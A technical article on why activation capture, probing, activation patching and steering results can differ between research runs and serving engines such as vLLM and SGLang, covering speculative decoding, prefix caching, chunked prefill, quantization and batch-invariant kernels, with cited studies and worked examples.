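With speculative decoding, an engine computes activations for tokens that never appear in the reply, so a hook can return vectors from outside the conversation even when it captures the right tensor. Caching lets the engine skip the computation for some prompt tokens, which leaves the hook nothing to capture for them. Both techniques also change how many tokens the engine processes together, which changes the rounding.

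### Drafting, checking and resampling

Loading the weights takes up most of a decode step, so when few requests are running, processing five tokens takes almost as long as processing one. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced speculative decoding, which uses this. A fast draft method, often a much smaller model, predicts the next few tokens. The large model, called the target, then processes all the predicted tokens in one pass, and the engine keeps those that pass a test.

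Let q(x) be the probability that the draft model gives a token x, and p(x) the probability that the target gives it. The engine accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from max(0, p(x) − q(x)), rescaled to sum to 1. If it accepts every guess, it draws one extra token from the target. Checking four guesses therefore produces between one and five new tokens.

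Suppose the text so far reads "The truth is the", and the draft model proposes "best defense we know". For each proposed token, the engine draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the token if the number is no higher than its acceptance probability.

| Guess | q | p | Acceptance probability | Random number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.71 | Accepted |
| defense | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.22 | Accepted |
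| we | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.83 | Rejected |
| know | 0.70 | 0.80 | not needed | not needed | Discarded |

The target liked "know" even more than the draft model did, but only on the assumption that "we" came before it.

Suppose the other candidates for the third position are "against" (q = 0.3, p = 0.5) and "a" (q = 0.1, p = 0.2). The differences p − q are 0.2 and 0.1, so the engine picks "against" with probability 2/3 and "a" with probability 1/3.

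Speculative decoding gives "against" exactly the probability that the target model assigns it. The draft model proposes "against" 30 percent of the time, and the engine always accepts it. The draft model proposes "we" 60 percent of the time, and the engine rejects half of those guesses, which is 30 percent of all guesses. Two-thirds of the replacements are "against", so its total probability is 0.3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.5. Leviathan and colleagues prove that this works for any draft and target distributions. A poor draft model makes the engine slower but doesn't change the distribution of its text.

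### What the guarantee covers

The proof takes the target model's probabilities as given, so it applies to a real engine only if the checking pass computes the same probabilities as ordinary decoding. This is true in exact arithmetic but not on a GPU, which rounds. The proof also doesn't guarantee the same text for a particular request, because speculative and ordinary decoding use their random numbers differently.

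Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) developed the method independently in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. They claim only that it preserves the distribution "within hardware numerics", and they don't expect identical text even when the engine always picks the top token. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* gives the same qualification.

Speculative decoding produces replies from nearly the same distribution as ordinary decoding, so researchers can use speculative runs to measure how often a feature is active across many replies. However, these runs are not guaranteed to reproduce the activations behind a particular reply.

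### Activations of rejected tokens

In the example, the checking pass processes "the", which is already part of the text, and the four guessed tokens. A hook returns a vector for each of the five. The vectors for "the", "best" and "defense" belong to the reply, while those for "we" and "know" belong to a continuation that the user never saw. The replacement, "against", has no activation until the next pass.

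The hook runs before the engine accepts or rejects the draft tokens, so a capture tool has to wait for that step and then drop the rejected tokens' vectors. The engine removes or overwrites those tokens' keys and values in its cache, but not the copies a hook has already saved.

If the engine accepts each guess with probability 0.8, a pass with four guesses produces on average

(1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8) = 3.36 tokens,

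by Leviathan and colleagues' formula. The same number of the five captured vectors are valid, so a third belong to rejected text. At an acceptance probability of 0.6, more than half do. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, an engineer's notes on a vLLM test, gives a real case in which 29 of 53 checking passes rejected all three guesses. At least 87 of the 212 vectors at each layer would have been invalid.

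Including vectors from rejected tokens would also overrepresent text to which the target model assigns low probability, because the engine rejects only tokens that the draft model gave a higher probability than the target did. A misuse monitor might flag a reply because the draft model proposed a harmful word that the engine then rejected. A tool that numbers vectors in order of arrival would also assign every vector after a rejected one to the wrong token.

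Keeping track of tokens is harder when an engine runs speculative decoding on many requests at once, because one request may accept five tokens while another accepts one. *Batch Speculative Decoding Done Right* (2025) reports that fast implementations can corrupt their output when the sequences become unequal in length. Even the activations of accepted tokens may then be computed from the wrong context.

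### Checking several tokens in one pass

The number of tokens in a pass, like batch size, affects how GPU kernels add numbers. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) found this effect without speculative decoding. On a quantized model, processing the last tokens of a text five at a time instead of one at a time shifted the token scores by up to about 0.1.

Khan and R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, compared replies from Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, in bf16 with and without speculative decoding. Ordinary decoding processed one token per pass, while speculative decoding checked up to four guessed tokens per pass. After at most 128 tokens, 90 of 150 replies differed. Repeating the ordinary run changed none of 60 replies. Each reply that differed first changed at a token where the top two scores were within 0.25 of each other. The changes were mostly in wording. Among 52 altered replies to multiple-choice questions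 where both versions named an option, the option never changed.

Speculative decoding changes both the checking pass and the keys and values it leaves in the cache. To separate these effects, Khan and R fed the same text to each run and counted how often the top token differed from ordinary decoding.

| How the model processed the text | Changed top tokens out of 5,253 |
|---|---|
| Several tokens per pass, cache from one-token passes | 40 |
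| One token per pass, cache from wider passes | 42 |
| Several tokens per pass, cache from wider passes | 37 |
| Whole text in one pass | 43 |

The cache alone had about as much effect as the checking pass alone. A token can therefore carry rounding differences from earlier speculation even if the engine processes it by itself.

The last row matches how researchers usually replay a finished conversation. The replay differed from ordinary decoding about as much as speculative decoding did, so replay and ordinary decoding are not good substitutes for each other when a researcher needs exact numbers.

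Speculative decoding doesn't seem to make the results less accurate. Compared with an fp32 run, ordinary decoding had a different top token at 34 of 5,380 positions, and speculative decoding at 24. The counts are too small to show that speculation is more accurate.

*Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) provides strong evidence that rounding causes speculative decoding to produce different text from ordinary decoding. In a test on 1,190 prompts, a model that drafts and checks its own tokens produced the same text as ordinary decoding for 45 percent of prompts in bf16, 87 percent in fp16 and 100 percent in fp32. In bf16, the text matched for 88 percent of English grammar corrections but only 11 percent of English poems, probably because a poem offers many nearly equal choices for the next word.

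*SpecPilot* (2026) points out that a checking pass in a lower-precision format can change tokens even where there is no near-tie. If speculation changes a token that the target model clearly preferred, an engineer should look for a bug or a different number format before attributing the change to the order of addition.

These studies measured scores and text, not the residual stream. Checking more tokens is similar to enlarging the batch, so a reasonable guess is that bf16 activations change by about 1 percent, as they did when Khatri changed the batch size.

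Reproducing a speculative run also requires knowing how many tokens each pass checked. On their GPU, Khan and R got bit-identical scores from passes of two and three tokens, and from passes of four, five and six, but one-token passes matched none of the larger ones. When they padded every decode pass to five tokens, replies with and without speculation were identical on all 100 prompts. But production engines may not keep the number of tokens per pass constant. vLLM (2026) describes a feature, released in August, that chooses how many guesses to check at each step.

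### Why a vLLM test failed on L4 GPUs

The vLLM test mentioned above generates two replies to the same prompt, always choosing the most likely token. One run uses the EAGLE draft method and processes four tokens per checking pass, while the other processes one token per decode step. The test enables vLLM's batch-invariant setting, which should prevent this difference from changing the reply, but on L4 GPUs the replies sometimes diverged, in one case at token 33 and in another at token 81.

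*Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* traces the failures to two operations that the setting didn't cover. The output projection, which turns the final activation into token scores, used a standard kernel. After the engineer fixed this, the replies still diverged, because PyTorch's compiler had generated its own normalization kernel instead of using vLLM's batch-invariant one. With both problems fixed, the test passed consistently.

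The projection comes after the last layer, so it can't affect the residual stream at that token. Normalization happens twice in every layer, so this gap could change activations throughout the model even though the operator has turned on batch invariance.

On A100 GPUs, the test passed all 20 times, though matching tokens don't prove that the activations matched.

The diagnosis explains why the replies could differ, but not fully why they differed only sometimes. According to the notes, this is because some runs never reach a close enough tie, but repeated runs of the same prompt should reach the same ties. Timing or software changes between runs may have contributed.

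The engineer fixed the projection in vLLM itself but fixed the normalization only in the test's settings. For some models on GPUs of the L4's generation or newer, vLLM now runs its batch-invariant mode without PyTorch's compiler, which should close the normalization gap. Anyone who needs batch-invariant activations should still test the exact model and GPU.

### How vLLM extracts activations through the draft-model path

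vLLM already had code to deliver activations from several of the target's layers to draft models such as those of the EAGLE-3 method. Its built-in extraction feature sends them to a dummy draft model instead. As Schmitt-Ulms explains, the dummy model has an attention layer that computes no attention and simply writes the activations into its own KV cache. A connector, a component that vLLM otherwise uses to move cache entries between machines, then saves them to disk.

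Storing activations in the cache solves a memory problem. For a text of 8,000 tokens, activations from four layers of Qwen3-8B take 268 MB in a 16-bit format, and the engine may have to hold them for many requests at once. vLLM already allocates and frees cache memory for each request, so it can manage the activations the same way.

When the feature came out in vLLM 0.18, it saved activations only for prompt tokens, and Schmitt-Ulms recommended generating just one token per request. An earlier version of vLLM's manual page has no option to save activations for generated tokens, but the newer page describes a setting that does this, `include_output_tokens`.

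An engine set up for extraction may still compute activations differently from the production engine. Operators name the dummy model in the setting normally used for a real draft model, so the engine apparently can't speculate and extract activations at the same time. The manual also requires users to turn off chunked prefill, which splits long prompts, even though Schmitt-Ulms lists support for it as a benefit of the design. The newer examples omit the switch for this, which the older page's examples include, so a user who copies them should add it.

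### Shared prefixes and split prompts

Suppose an operator puts the same 1,000 tokens of instructions before every user's message. With prefix caching, the engine reuses the instructions' keys and values, so when a 50-token message arrives, the forward pass processes little more than those 50 tokens. An ordinary hook therefore returns activations for almost none of the instruction tokens.

Prefix caching could change a monitor's output because the engine doesn't recompute activations for cached tokens. If requests share 1,000 tokens of instructions and each adds a user message of about 50 tokens, a probe that averages over the whole prompt would average about 1,050 tokens for the first request and about 50 for later ones that reuse the cache. Whether the instructions are still cached when a request arrives depends on other users' traffic. An operator can avoid the problem by having the probe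 read only the user's message, or by storing the activations alongside the keys and values. vLLM's extraction stores the activations, so it can return them for a shared prefix, but they come from the earlier request's forward pass.

Reused keys and values also contain the rounding errors of the batch in which the engine first computed them. Averaging over the requests that reuse the entries doesn't remove these errors. Khan and R's cache test gives a rough idea of the effect on later tokens: using a cache from wider passes changed the top token at 0.8 percent of positions, although the test altered only the cache entries for generated text.

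Chunked prefill makes the computation depend on load in another way, because ongoing replies get the first share of each step's token budget. If the budget is 2,048 tokens, the first chunk of a long prompt has 2,008 tokens when 40 chats each need one token, and 1,948 when 100 chats do. A different split changes the shape of each pass, which can change the rounding.

When an engine processes a long prompt in chunks, a capture tool has to join the activations from those chunks in the right order. If it keeps only the activations from the last chunk, it will have those for the last prompt token, which are enough for many probes, but it will miss most of the prompt.

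The difference could be larger if the engine stores its cache in 8 bits, because later chunks then read rounded keys and values, whereas a single pass might have used the 16-bit ones it had just computed.

### A study of decoding with and without a cache

*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, April 2026) reports that ordinary cached decoding and decoding that recomputes the whole text at every step produced different text in all 31,500 pairs of replies tested in fp16. The tests ran three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on 700 math problems in Hugging Face's Transformers, with three ways of choosing tokens and five random seeds. In a smaller fp32 test, no tokens changed.

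Chodavarapu and Xu used activation patching to locate the difference between the cached and uncached runs. They copied the residual stream from the cached run into the uncached run at the first decode step. Patching single layers had a median effect of almost zero, and patching all layers at once increased the difference by 3 to 5 percent on average. They concluded that the difference lies in the KV cache.

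The paper's measurements suggest that something other than rounding made the runs differ. Activations after the prompt were identical in both runs, so both should have chosen the same first token when picking the highest score. Yet the median pair differed from the first token. At the next step, Mistral's first-layer activations in the two runs were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.015. The paper's measured rounding error for fp16 sums was about 0.036 percent, which is far too small to cause this. Comparing different tokens, or the same tokens at different positions, could produce a difference this large.

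The main experiment also disagrees with the follow-up that tested fp32. The table gives the KL divergence between the two runs' next-token probabilities.

| Experiment | KL divergence | Changed output |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, fp16 | 10.7 to 12.8 | All pairs of replies |
| Follow-up, fp16 | 0.11 to 0.12 | Flip rate of about 1% |
| Follow-up, fp32 | about 0.00000003 | None |

The follow-up stopped after 32 tokens instead of 128, but that alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap. The fp32 test shows that rounding can explain the small fp16 difference in the follow-up, but not the huge one in the main experiment. Chodavarapu and Xu claim that fp32 reduced the divergence by more than eight orders of magnitude, but that figure mixes the two experiments. Within the follow-up, fp32 reduced the divergence by a factor of about four to five million.

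When Mistral always chose the top token, it solved 6.6 percent of the problems with a cache and 2.0 percent without one. Rounding might change individual answers but should not triple the score, so this difference also points to a fault.

The patching result is weak evidence for where the difference lies. An uncached run recomputes everything from the text at each step, so a patch at the first step affects later steps only if it changes the chosen token. If the difference was spread evenly over the 32 steps, even a perfect patch at the first step would have removed only about 3 percent of it. Chodavarapu and Xu acknowledge that they never patched the cache itself and call doing so the most important next experiment.

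Khan and R came closer to that experiment. Whenever the top two scores were close, they discarded the speculative result and recomputed the token in a one-token pass. Even so, 58 of 100 replies differed from ordinary decoding, compared with 61 under plain speculation. When they also rebuilt the cache entries for the generated text with one-token passes, all 100 replies matched ordinary decoding. The cache can therefore carry rounding differences forward, as Chodavarapu and Xu argued, but the effect is much smaller than their main experiment suggests. When Khan and R compared cached decoding with a single pass over the whole text, the top token changed at less than 1 percent of positions, even in the coarser bf16 format.

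## Whether activation patching results can be reproduced on a serving engine

Activation patching is more vulnerable than probing to differences between engines because it depends on three runs, while a probe reads an activation from only one. Patching writes an activation into one run and compares the output with the outputs of the other two, so rounding in any of the three can change the result.

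### The patching score and its error

Suppose a researcher gives a model the clean prompt "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, the second sentence starts with "Mary" instead, so the answer is "John". For each run, the researcher takes the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". They then run the corrupted prompt again, replace one activation with its value from the clean run, and compute

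patching score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the clean logit difference is 3 and the corrupted one is −1, the gap is 4. A patch that raises the corrupted run's logit difference to 1 scores (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, so the replaced activation accounts for half the gap.

The comparison of Transformers and vLLM in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives a rough scale for the error in this score. A token's log probability differed between the two programs with a standard deviation δ of 0.079 in the dense model and 0.336 in the mixture-of-experts model. If the errors are independent, a logit difference, which involves two tokens, has an error of √2·δ. A patching score near 0 depends mainly on two logit differences, the patched and the corrupted one. If the researcher computes the whole score once on each engine, the two results therefore differ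 by about

2δ / gap.

With a gap of 4, this is 4 points in 100 for the dense model and 17 for the mixture-of-experts model.

| Model | Gap of 4, one prompt | Gap of 4, average of 100 prompts | Gap of 1, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4 points | 0.4 points | 16 points |
| Mixture-of-experts | 17 points | 1.7 points | 67 points |

These figures may be too high because the log-probability differences at one position share a term that cancels in a logit difference. The patched and corrupted runs also process the same text, so their errors may partly cancel. But the mixture-of-experts model occasionally produces very large errors. About one log probability in a thousand differed by more than 2.06, and the largest difference was 10.47, compared with 0.31 and 1.00 in the dense model. A shift of 2.06 in one logit moves the score by 52 points when the gap is 4, so a few prompts can distort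 an average.

The estimate applies only when the runs come from different engines. On a single engine with fixed settings and batch size, Cankaya's repeated runs were bitwise identical, so the score would also be identical.

Mixing engines within one score is riskier than computing the whole score on one engine. Suppose a researcher does the clean and corrupted runs in PyTorch but the patched run in vLLM. If vLLM consistently shifts results toward "Mary" by 0.2, that adds 5 points to every score. Averaging over more prompts won't remove this shift, because averaging removes only random error. If all three runs use vLLM, the 0.2 cancels.

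### The null patch

A researcher can measure the noise in a patching setup with null patches. To make one, they record an activation from the corrupted prompt, run the prompt again and write the same vector back at the same place. In exact arithmetic, a null patch would score 0. If 200 null patches give scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, a real patch that scores 2 points on one prompt is within the noise.

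The null patch should go through the same steps as the real one. If the real patch inserts activations from PyTorch into vLLM, the null patch should also record the corrupted activation in PyTorch and insert it into vLLM. Its score then includes the effect of numerical differences between the two programs.

On an engine with fixed batches, a null patch within the engine may score exactly 0, which can give false confidence. A real patch changes the numbers in every later layer, so they round differently. This rounding error is part of the real patch's score, even though it repeats exactly. Researchers can estimate its size by repeating the real patch at several batch sizes.

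A null patch also can't detect a hook that reads and writes the wrong tensor. In vLLM, for example, a Llama layer outputs two tensors, and a hook that copies only the first passes the null test, but in a real patch it replaces only the MLP's contribution. If the hook instead writes a complete residual stream into the first tensor, the next layer still adds the second tensor to it, so a clean stream of (2, 1) becomes (5, 0) when the second tensor still holds (3, −1).

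Researchers can detect both mistakes with a full patch, which replaces the residual stream at every token position after one layer with the clean run's values. All later computation depends only on that stream, so the output should match the clean run and the score should be 1, apart from rounding. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens.

### Writing into a served model

The first source of error is the inserted activation. In the workflow that Ko and colleagues recommend for vLLM-Hook, researchers can insert a steering vector from a PyTorch run directly into the served model. Khatri found a disagreement of about 1 percent between bf16 runs. If the clean and corrupted activations differ by only 10 percent, a disagreement of that size is a tenth of the change the patch is supposed to make. Recording both activations on the serving engine avoids most of this error.

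Tools that steer a model don't necessarily let researchers patch it. The *vLLM-lens* documentation shows how to add a vector at chosen layers and token positions, but no option to replace an activation. A researcher could get nearly the same result by recording the corrupted activation a and the clean activation a*, then adding a* − a when rerunning the corrupted prompt. If rounding makes the activation a + e in the rerun, the result is a* + e, whereas replacement would give a*. The documentation's example also turns on `norm_match`, which appears to rescale the added vector to match the activation's length. The sum would then generally not be close to a*, so patching requires turning `norm_match` off and setting the scale to 1.

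vLLM-Hook's built-in steering keeps vLLM's recorded CUDA graphs, but a replacement would probably need a custom PyTorch hook, which works only without them. The clean and corrupted runs should then do without the graphs too, because the engine may otherwise use different kernels.

With tensor parallelism, every GPU holds a copy of the residual stream, so an edit has to change every copy. If a hook changes the stream on only one of two GPUs, only half of the next layer's attention heads receive the edited values. vLLM-Lens avoids this by applying steering on every GPU.

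**Rounding can erase a small edit.** In a bf16 residual stream, rounding can remove small values added by a hook, just as it can remove those added by a layer. A steering vector with many small entries can lose much of its effect this way, and repeating the run doesn't help because the same entries disappear every time. Replacing an activation is safer because rounding changes each new entry only slightly. Neither tool's documentation specifies the precision in which it adds a vector, but a researcher can capture the stream before and after the edit and subtract to see how much of the vector was added.

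**An edit can change which experts process a token.** This may be part of the patch's effect, if the router's choice depends on the replaced activation. But when experts are nearly tied, the same edit can lead the router to select different ones in PyTorch and on the engine, and the two patching scores then describe different computations. Recording the routes in the corrupted, null-patched and patched runs would help, because if the null patch changes routes, some of the changes under the real patch are noise. None of vLLM-Hook's built-in components records routes or holds them fixed, and the vLLM-Lens documentation doesn't describe either feature.

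**The KV cache can hide a patch or spread it to other requests.** According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the engine identifies each cached block by its tokens and the tokens before it, and prefix caching "won't change model outputs". The second claim depends on the tokens alone determining the keys and values, which they no longer do once a hook edits the residual stream.

If a researcher runs a long corrupted prompt and then sends it again with a patch near the beginning, the engine may reuse the keys and values it stored for those tokens during the first run, so the hook never makes the edit. If the patched run comes first, the unpatched run may reuse keys and values that the patch altered. In both cases, the two runs look more alike than they should, and the score falls toward 0. On a shared server, another user whose prompt begins with the same text could also receive the altered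 entries.

Neither Ko and colleagues nor the vLLM-Lens documentation mentions this problem, though the tools' code may handle it. The simplest precaution is to turn off prefix caching. A full patch would reveal a missing edit by scoring well below 1, but a null patch wouldn't, because it should score 0 with or without the edit.

An edit can also affect later turns of the same conversation. *Improving Activation Steering*, a project page on steering in dialogue, calls this "KV-cache contamination": the model keeps reusing the keys and values of steered tokens, and its replies become less coherent over several turns. Turning off the steering vector after the first reply doesn't remove those keys and values from the cache.

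### Circuit discovery at 8 bits

There is little direct evidence on patching in serving engines. None of the studies below computed the same patching score both on a serving engine and in a research run. They test interventions at reduced precision, which is only one way a served model can differ from the research version.

The most worrying result comes from automated circuit discovery, which looks for the parts of a model that perform a particular task. The ACDC algorithm tests the connections between components one at a time. It replaces a connection's value with the one from a corrupted prompt, and removes the connection if the output changes by less than a threshold.

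*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) ran ACDC with all weights and activations rounded from 32 to 8 bits, and also with the attention head under test kept at 32 bits. The table shows each version's AUROC for identifying the connections in known circuits, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Full precision | Everything in 8 bits | Tested head in fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify who receives an object | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
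| Choose a later year | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Complete a Python docstring | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to rounding, which can erase small changes in a sum. In the 8-bit format they discuss, which has 3 mantissa bits, neighboring values between 8 and 16 are 1 apart. If patching a connection changes a sum from 8 to 8.4, the result rounds back to 8, and the algorithm removes the connection even though it matters.

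The third column doesn't show that protecting the tested head is enough, because that version also kept everything outside attention in bf16 and converted the heads' results to fp32 before combining them. Some of the improvement may come from adding the contributions more precisely. In a separate test on the first task, even with the tested head protected, the AUROC fell from 0.96 with the other heads at 16 bits to 0.61 with them at 4 bits.

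An FP8 serving engine should do better than the middle column because it normally uses scale factors and keeps the residual stream in 16 bits. The test also used only GPT-2 and two even smaller models. Still, a circuit search that relies on tiny changes in a model's output can fail in 8 bits even when the model answers well, so good benchmark scores are no evidence that the search will work.

### Tracing quantization damage to attention heads

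Sathyanarayanan and Xu used patching to find where 4-bit activations damage a model. They ran the same prompt through the full-precision model as the clean run and the quantized model as the corrupted run. They then replaced the outputs of selected heads in the quantized model with their full-precision outputs and measured the share of lost log probability this recovered.

The main task was retrieval, in which the model sees 16 pairs of random tokens and must recall the partner of one of them. The researchers ranked heads on 500 examples with a gradient-based estimate, then patched the heads on 500 new examples. They rotated the activations before rounding.

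| Model | Attention heads | Retrieval loss recovered by the top 30 heads | Top 12 heads that help alone, retrieval | Top 12 heads that help alone, induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 71% | 0 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 74% | 1 | 10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 448 | 59% | 2 | 11 |

A few dozen heads therefore account for most of the retrieval damage, but almost none of them matters alone. Restoring the signal from one top head to another didn't help for any of the 378 connections tested. In induction, the simpler task of repeating what followed an earlier token, most of the top heads helped individually. A researcher who patched only one head at a time would have found the induction heads but missed nearly all the retrieval damage.

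The same 30 heads also recovered 96 percent of the loss from random noise of equal size on Llama-3.2-3B, and 55 percent on Qwen3-1.7B. These heads may simply be where retrieval is most sensitive to any error. On Qwen3-4B, they recovered none of the loss from noise, though that estimate is very uncertain.

The appendix also gives an example of an unstable patching score. When the researchers rotated one of Qwen3-4B's inputs in smaller blocks, quantization lowered the average log probability by only 0.15. Restoring the top 30 heads recovered 207 percent of that loss, with a 95 percent interval from 131 to 644 percent. A score above 100 percent means the patched model did better than the full-precision one, and dividing by such a small loss magnified the difference.

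In that same setting, the log probability for individual examples changed by as much as 9 between GPUs, a factor of about 8,000 in probability. Sathyanarayanan and Xu therefore made every comparison within a single run. This is an extreme case from a numerically fragile model with simulated quantization, but it shows that comparing a patched result from one GPU with a baseline from another can be useless even when the average damage is small.

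Knowing which heads matter had limited practical use. Keeping the top ten heads in 8 bits recovered 23 to 34 percent of the lost retrieval accuracy, but protecting heads this way made no clear difference on trivia questions or long documents. Similarly, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and using circuits, reports that using circuits to choose which components to keep at higher precision did about as well as spreading the precision evenly.

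### Steering vectors in quantized models

Steering seems to tolerate low precision much better than circuit discovery does. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) tested four models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights, computing a separate steering vector at each precision from the same pairs of contrasting texts. The 8-bit vectors had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit ones, and the 4-bit vectors had 0.945 to 0.990.

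The text pairs were the same, so sampling can't explain the differences, though it might have in the comparison Varshney criticized. Even at the lowest cosine similarity, 0.945, a vector from the 16-bit model would have 94.5 percent of its length along the 4-bit model's direction. Bhandari and Wade didn't try this transfer, because they gave each model the vector computed at its own precision.

After quantization, the steering strength needed for a given effect on sentiment was between 0.74 and 1.12 times that of the 16-bit model, with no consistent increase or decrease. Such a difference matters most near the strength at which steering breaks the model. When Bhandari and Wade steered the length of Mistral-7B's reasoning, the model worked normally only at strengths from −4 to 4. Beyond that range, it began to produce empty or endless replies. A researcher who moves a steering vector to a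 quantized model should therefore measure its effect at several strengths instead of reusing one setting.

Quantization can also change a model's performance more than steering does. Quantizing Mistral's weights to 4 bits lowered its accuracy on grade-school math from 54.5 to 36.5 percent before Bhandari and Wade applied any steering vector. The control for a steered 4-bit model must therefore be an unsteered 4-bit model, or the researcher will attribute the damage from quantization to the vector.

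In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) tested the transfer on two models of about 2 billion parameters, aiming to make their text less toxic. Ordinary steering adds the difference between the average activations of non-toxic and toxic texts. Makarov's method sorts activations into clusters and steers each token mainly according to its nearest clusters.

Makarov fitted this method at full precision, applied it to the 4-bit models, and compared it with a version fitted on those models. The transferred version never left significantly more toxicity than the refitted one, but the 95 percent intervals include increases of up to 14 percent of the toxicity that ordinary steering leaves. Refitting at 4 bits changed the average push by 11 to 13 percent of its length, about as much as it changed the ordinary steering vector.

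These results are consistent if errors can hide the effects of small interventions but not large ones. A steering vector can be 10 percent off and still make a model's text much more polite, but ACDC depends on measuring the slight change in output caused by one connection among thousands.

### Large effects and close rankings

Suppose a patching study reports scores of 0.60 for head A, 0.05 for head B and 0.03 for head C. The estimated error for one prompt on a dense model is 0.04, so head A would still clearly stand out on another engine, but heads B and C could easily switch order.

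More prompts can settle the heads' order if the errors are random. The difference between two heads' scores has about the same error as a single score near 0, because both depend on the difference between two runs. Reducing that error to 1 point, half the difference between B and C, would take about 16 prompts on the dense model and 280 on the mixture-of-experts model. Occasional large routing errors could increase the second number.

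If quantization has changed what the heads do, using more prompts will not restore the ranking. Quantization can also raise a score without changing the patch's effect, by shrinking the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences. If a patch adds 2 to the logit difference in both models, but quantization reduces the gap from 4 to 3, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Readers could tell these cases apart if researchers published the clean, corrupted and patched logit differences along with the score.

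A researcher claiming that one attention head matters a great deal could reasonably find the head in PyTorch and confirm its effect with a few dozen patches on the engine. A researcher publishing a full circuit for a served model, including its weakest connections, should run the search on the served weights and report how many connections change with batch size.

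## How served runs can be made repeatable and checked from outside

If an engine added the terms of every sum in the same order at every batch size, other users' requests could no longer change a patching score or a probe's output. vLLM and SGLang both offer a mode that aims to keep the order fixed in this way. The mode slows the engine down, and it doesn't undo quantization or correct a hook that captures the wrong tensor.

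### Fixing the order of addition

*CoRun* illustrates the fix with a sum of four numbers on two cores. A fast kernel computes (a + b) + (c + d) for a batch of one token and ((a + b) + c) + d for a batch of four. A batch-invariant kernel computes (a + b) + (c + d) in both cases. Splitting each sum between the cores is unnecessary work with four tokens, but never splitting leaves one core idle with a single token. Any fixed order is therefore slower than the best one at some batch sizes.

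A batch-invariant normalization kernel adds a token's squares in the same order for any batch size. The batch-invariant kernel for matrix multiplication uses one tile size and does not split a sum across cores. According to the code notes for vLLM's *batch invariant* module, each program computes one tile of the output and adds the products in a fixed order.

Batch-invariant kernels are slower. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) timed a matrix multiplication from Llama 3.1 8B's MLP. NVIDIA's standard kernel reached 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant one reached 194 trillion. The gap is partly because the batch-invariant kernel doesn't use some newer hardware features, so better engineering could recover some of the speed.

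An attention kernel can fix the size of each group of cached tokens instead of the number of groups. With groups of 256, a 1,000-token cache always splits into 256, 256, 256 and 232. SGLang fixes the group size in two of its attention backends and turns splitting off in a third, FlashAttention 3, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

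When the scheduler splits a long prompt into chunks, it also has to cut between these groups, not inside them. LMSYS gives an example with two 6,000-token prompts, a limit of 8,192 tokens per step and groups of 2,048 tokens. Normally, SGLang would fill the step with the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, which cuts the second prompt's second group after 144 tokens. The position of this cut depends on the length of the first prompt, and that prompt may belong to another user. In deterministic mode, SGLang stops after 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves its whole second group for the next step.

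Even with batch-invariant kernels, results can change with batch size if the engine uses batch size to choose between kernels, because each kernel may have a different fixed order of operations. The deterministic modes therefore keep one conservative kernel for each operation, as Xin and colleagues explain.

Fixing the order of addition also doesn't help when FP8 activations share one scale across the batch. The engine sets that scale so that the largest activation in the batch becomes 448, the largest value in the FP8 format with 3 mantissa bits. If the largest activation is 44.8, the scale is 0.1, and an entry of 10.3 becomes 103, rounds to 104 and is scaled back to 10.4. If another user's token contains an entry of 448, the scale is 1 and the same entry rounds to 10. The result therefore depends on the content of other requests, not just their number. Xin and colleagues point out that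 batch-invariant FP8 needs a separate scale for each token or scales fixed in advance.

### Support and slowdown in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM still labels its mode a beta. An older version of the manual page limited it to NVIDIA's H- and B-series GPUs, but it now also covers the A100's generation, AMD's Instinct GPUs and some Intel ones. The list of tested models includes DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS, and FP8 and 4-bit versions of Qwen3. With tensor parallelism, the mode doesn't yet support models whose combined tensors are not a multiple of 16 bytes in size, though every tested model meets that condition.

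In August 2026, vLLM's to-do list for the mode, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), still had prefix caching, NVIDIA's 4-bit format NVFP4 and speculative decoding under "nice to have". The list lags behind the code, since it also includes AMD support, which already exists. Prefix caching worked in Xin and colleagues' tests of the mode. The current manual page mentions neither NVFP4 nor speculative decoding, so operators should assume that both are unsupported.

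SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists six attention backends for its deterministic mode. The prefix cache doesn't work in this mode with FlashInfer, one of the most common backends. On some recent AMD GPUs, another backend works only without speculative decoding, and its prefill needs a bf16 cache.

Measured slowdowns vary widely, and the tests used different workloads. LMSYS timed 256 requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU at three text lengths. Gond and colleagues had SGLang answer 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. The repeatable mode slowed all 11, and total throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Xin and colleagues replayed chats and long documents at several loads.

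| Test | Engine | Slowdown in deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Qwen3-8B, one GPU | SGLang | 1.24 to 1.55 times |
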